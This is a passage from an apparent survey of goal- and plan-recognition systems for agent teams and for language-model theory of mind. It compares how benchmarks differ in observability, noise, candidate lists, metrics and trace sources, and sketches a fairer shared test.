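Even when given every action, GPT-5.4 failed to identify the true goal in 23 percent of block-stacking problems. In one case, it got the final order of a stack of ten blocks wrong. PDDL-MIND uses an ordinary program for this kind of state tracking, which could leave the language model only the task of choosing between goals. But the block-stacking problems had only one agent, so the results don't show how well this approach would work for teams.

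### What the answer options give away

Most of the recognizers described so far also receive a list of candidate goals, but MuMA-ToM narrows the choice much further. If a person's belief, social goal and view of the other person's goal could each take three values, an observer would have to compare 27 combinations. A question that fixes two of these variables leaves only three, and Shi and colleagues made sure that one option was always clearly the most likely. They needed to fix these variables because many scenes would otherwise be ambiguous. But an observer in a real home would have to recognize that ambiguity, and a multiple-choice score doesn't measure that ability.

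Because so much is fixed in advance, simple rules can answer many of the questions. If Kevin finds nothing where Jessica sent him, we can infer whether she meant to help from what she believed, and vice versa. Liao and colleagues answered 199 of the 300 belief questions, all correctly, by matching the options against the person's record.

Qian and colleagues also built a version of their program with no language model at all. It scored 93.7 percent on MuMA-ToM, about the same as people. They had refined its rules using the test questions, though not the answers, so the rules may exploit patterns in how the scenes were generated. On BigToM, a benchmark with more varied stories, the same approach scored only 6.8 percent. A high score on MuMA-ToM is therefore weak evidence that a model could infer people's motives in unfamiliar situations.

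AutoToM's task is harder than choosing from the list because it must propose values for the hidden variables that the question doesn't mention. Zhang and colleagues report that it sometimes proposes irrelevant values or overlooks a variable that matters. Like STABR, it cannot recover an explanation that it never proposed.

Models also do worse on some tests that offer no list of motives. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models attributed less intention to the movements of animated triangles than typical adults do, as scored with a rubric. In *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026), models controlled two characters that had to cooperate or compete using speech, movement, gaze and facial expressions. Most models could not produce consistent nonverbal signals, and even when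 the signals were present, the models failed to interpret them and respond.

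## What the benchmarks test and how far scores can be compared

Researchers have usually built a new test for each new recognizer. Rieffer-Champlin could still sort seven team recognizers by what they can handle: two need a complete and correct trace, and five tolerate missing or noisy observations. Ranking recognizers by their scores is much harder, because the tests differ in almost everything that affects a score:

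| System | Domain | Agents | Teams hidden? | What the observer has | Missing or wrong observations | Source of traces | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Simulated evacuation | 11 | No | Plan and team hierarchies, average durations, message patterns | Most changes of state unannounced; 10% of messages hidden in one test | Missions by the team itself | Team's state correct at 22 to 45 points per mission |
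| Squad plan ranking | Simulated military scenarios | 100 | No | Library of 100 plans, team assignments | 0–50% of behaviours replaced | Simulated runs of library plans | Rank of the correct plan |
| Branch and price | Block words, intrusion detection | 8–40 | Yes | Library of 10 or 5 plans | None | Random teams carrying out library plans | Running time |
| DARE | Blocks, driverlog, rovers | 20–100 | Yes | Action model, initial state, 11 goals | 0–50% missing | Generated traces; DARE's formula defines the right answer | Goal and all team plans correct |
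| MAPRAP | Team Blocks | 1–5 | Yes | Action model, initial state, 64 or 873 goals on average | None | Planner with the same action model | Precision, recall and accuracy at each step |
| Shvo and colleagues | Depots, ZenoTravel, Rovers, Satellites | Several | Not inferred | Action model, initial state, 4 goals | 0–90% missing; 12% added | Planner | True goal ranked first |
| Bayesian Delegation | Kitchen | 2–3 | No | Recipe, full view of the kitchen | None | The cooks' own play | Time to finish; match with human judgements |
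| Build-tree model | StarCraft | 1 opponent | No | Build trees and their timing from replays | 0–80% of sightings removed | Games between skilled players | Distance from the true build tree |
| MAGR-BB | Blocks | 4 | Yes, but known to be two pairs | Trained policy, world state, 1,092 goals per team | None; up to 20% of steps random | Apparently runs of the trained policy | First choice correct; latency |
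| LIMP | Household scenes | 2 | Helping or hindering is hidden | Video, text, three possible answers | Video and text each omit part of the story | Planner | Share of questions right |

Only three of these ten evaluations, those of DARE, MAPRAP and MAGR-BB, hide the division into teams and check whether the observer finds it.

### Four blocks worlds

Four of the systems use block-stacking tasks, but the rules differ too much to rank the systems by score. Banerjee and Kraemer measured running times, so they have no accuracy scores to compare with the others.

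The other three systems each have a perfect score, but on different measures. DARE always gave complete answers on traces without gaps, MAPRAP never dropped the right answer, and MAGR-BB's first choice was always right at the end of the trace.

The three also differ in how they use the end of the trace. DARE requires the goal to be true after the last step. MAGR-BB subtracts 2 from a team's score if its supposed goal is not true when the trace ends, which makes that goal about seven times less likely. MAPRAP is not told that the trace has ended. When a team has finished the stack ABCD, MAPRAP has to keep every taller stack that begins with ABCD as a possible goal, while a system that was told the team had stopped could drop them all. MAPRAP's precision would probably be much higher with that information.

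### Choices that raise scores

The tests of DARE, MAPRAP, MAGR-BB and the system by Shvo and colleagues always included the true goal in the list of candidates. If one trace in ten had a goal outside the list, an observer that must choose from the list could be right on at most 90 percent of traces, and its answers would not show which ones were wrong.

Complete plan libraries, such as those used to test Banerjee and colleagues' search and Zhuo and Li's MARS, help in the same way. Even a few missing plans can affect many traces. If a library lacked one plan in 20 and ten teams each chose a plan at random, at least one team would be using a missing plan in 40 percent of traces.

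Scores also rise when the traces come from the observer's own model. Argenta and Doyle use one action model both to simulate the agents and to recognize their plans. They say this makes the evaluation reliable. It does let them know the true plans for certain, but it also guarantees that the observer's model is correct. An observer's model of a real crew would leave out some of what people can do.

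The tests of MAPRAP and MAGR-BB kept the teams' blocks apart. Thomas and colleagues did this so that conflicts over resources would not confuse the results, which is reasonable in a test of search speed. They also point out that MAGR-BB can work without separate workspaces, as long as its scores do not depend on other teams' goals.

### One answer, several scores

Even on identical traces, one measure can make an observer look excellent and another can make it look useless. Suppose six agents work in three pairs, and each agent could have any of 20 goals. The observer makes a single mistake, about agent 6:

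| Agents | Truth | Observer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A team with goal A | A team with goal A |
| 3 and 4 | A team with goal B | A team with goal B |
| 5 and 6 | A team with goal C | 5 alone with goal C, 6 alone with goal D |

The same answer then gets these scores:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent–goal combinations correctly accepted or rejected | 118 of 120 (98%) |
| Pairs of agents correctly placed together or apart | 14 of 15 (93%) |
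| Agents with the right goal | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| True teams found exactly | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Complete hypothesis correct | 0 |

An observer that made this one mistake in every trace would score 98 percent on the kind of accuracy that Argenta and Doyle report and zero on the kind that Zhuo and colleagues report.

The strict measure also becomes harder to satisfy as the group grows. An observer that was right about each agent 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, would be right about every agent in 94 percent of traces with six agents, but in only 37 percent of traces with 100. Zhuo and colleagues attribute DARE's lower accuracy with more agents to the larger number of possible explanations, but some of the decline could come from the measure.

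Final accuracy doesn't measure how long the observer took to reach the right answer. MAGR-BB's final accuracy was 100 percent, but without noise it first identified all the teams and goals correctly at step 6.4 of 7.0 on average. Its first choice was therefore completely right for at most about 23 percent of the steps, though it could have had the teams alone right for up to 91 percent. A recognizer that identified all the teams and goals correctly from the second step onward would have the same final accuracy but be far more useful to someone who had to act on its answers.

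### Shared datasets for single agents

Single-agent recognizers are easier to compare because researchers have shared datasets for years. Abdelwahed and colleagues report that nearly all the methods they reviewed use either Ramírez and Geffner's problems or a later collection by Pereira and Meneguzzi, which covers 15 domains. To make a problem, Pereira and Meneguzzi start from a full plan and keep each action with a probability of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 percent. They do this up to three times per plan and discard duplicates. Such datasets usually also include versions with 10, 20 or 30 percent noise.

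The same level of observability can still mean very different amounts of evidence. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* gives these averages for the four domains it used:

| Domain | Candidate goals | Actions seen at 10% | Actions seen at 100% | Problems at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 20.3 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 246 |
| Campus | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 15 |
| Driverlog | 7.1 | 2.6 | 21.7 | 84 |
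| Dock-worker robots | 7.3 | 5.7 | 51.9 | 84 |

A random guess would be right half the time in Campus and about one time in 20 in the blocks world. Blocks problems make up 57 percent of the total at this level, so the overall average mostly reflects how well a recognizer handles them.

Shared data can also hide weaknesses that recognizers have in common. Planners that search in similar ways produced these traces, so a recognizer may do well only on the routes those planners prefer. In Abdelwahed and colleagues' test with five plans per goal, this problem was clearest when few actions were observed. With a tenth of the actions visible, the landmark recognizer's precision was 57 percent when it had to get at least one of the five right, but only 13 percent when it had to get all five. Its accuracy, which also counts correctly rejected goals, fell only from 89 to 76 percent.

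### What a percentage of gaps or noise means

DARE and the single-agent datasets both have tests with half of the observations missing, but the tasks are not equally hard. DARE's input marks where observations are missing, whereas the single-agent datasets remove actions without marking the gaps. If five of ten actions are missing without marks, there are 252 ways to place the gaps, even if the observer knows the plan had ten actions.

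Noise levels are even harder to compare. Sukthankar and Sycara (2011), in *Activity Recognition for Dynamic Multi-agent Teams*, describe their approach as robust to sensor noise and errors in classifying behaviour. Their earlier noise test changed the observer's labels, while the MAGR-BB test changed the agents' actions.

Shvo and colleagues instead added false observations. In one version, the number added was 12 percent of the number of true observations, and in the other it was 12 percent of the length of the true plan. If a plan has 50 actions and the observer sees five of them, the first rule adds about one false observation and the second adds six. Under the second rule, the observer then has more false observations than true ones at a noise level of "12 percent".

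### Material for tests with teams

The 2015 Competition of Distributed and Multiagent Planners (CoDMAP) is one source of multi-agent problems. Shvo and colleagues drew on it and on the older International Planning Competition for their four domains: Depots, ZenoTravel, Rovers and Satellites. Competition problems have a goal but no trace, so they had a planner solve each problem. They then sampled actions from the plan, gave the observer the effects of those actions, and wrote extra goals by hand to hide the true one.

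The same procedure could produce problems with hidden teams if researchers divided the agents into teams and gave each team a goal before running the planner. The domains would then test different abilities. In Depots, truck drivers depend on hoist operators, so their actions link the members of a team. Satellites can divide a list of observations without affecting each other, so a rule like DARE's would probably treat teammates as unrelated.

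More recently, in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025) released two public software packages for testing recognizers that learn from experience. The packages have six environments: two grid worlds, two mazes, a car park and a robot arm. Each set of problems has three to nine candidate goals, and the observer sees 30, 50, 70 or 100 percent of the trace, either as a continuous segment from the start or as a random sample.

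This last choice can affect scores a lot. In a sample run from the car park, one recognizer identified the goal 33 percent of the time when given the first 30 percent of the trace, but every time when given a random 30 percent. The run had only 30 tasks, but such a gap is plausible because a random sample usually includes moves close to the destination.

Some problems with comparison remain even with a common suite. GRAQL works only with a limited set of distinct states and actions, so it cannot run in the mazes. Shamir and colleagues also use the same trained agents to generate traces and to support the recognizers, so the traces may suit those recognizers unusually well.

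Like this suite, Abdelwahed and colleagues' 2026 dataset has only one agent per problem, so neither includes hidden teams. MAGR-BB's blocks world and the simulated air missions used to test MR-TGN, both from 2026, do hide the teams, but each is a single domain that researchers built to test their own program.

### A fair test

A fair test of team recognition would give every program the same traces. Since programs need different kinds of knowledge, each domain would need an action model, a plan library and separate training traces. The designers would assign the teams and goals before generating any traces, so the right answer did not depend on anyone's scoring formula. Several planners, and ideally people, would then carry out the plans.

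The designers could vary one difficulty at a time. They could remove the same number of entries from the trace at random, in one long gap, or from the start, and test false observations separately from wasteful behaviour. To measure the effect of competition, they could run each problem twice with the same teams and goals, once with enough blocks for everyone and once with a block that two teams both need.

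Some problems should omit the true goal from the list of candidate goals and the matching plan from the library, and let the observer answer "none of these". The score would have to count both correct and incorrect uses of that answer, or an observer could score well by overusing it.

Results should show running time and the accuracy for teams, goals and complete hypotheses after 10, 30, 50, 70 and 100 percent of the trace. They should also include scores for a simple program that treats every agent as working alone, because a team recognizer that cannot beat it gains nothing from observing the agents together. The test would need far more traces than most of these studies used. With 1,000 traces instead of DARE's 50, the standard error at 80 percent accuracy would fall from nearly 6 percentage points to 1.3.

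Some systems could not take part in such a test. Overseer needs messages, and the cooks in Bayesian Delegation change the trace by acting on what they infer.
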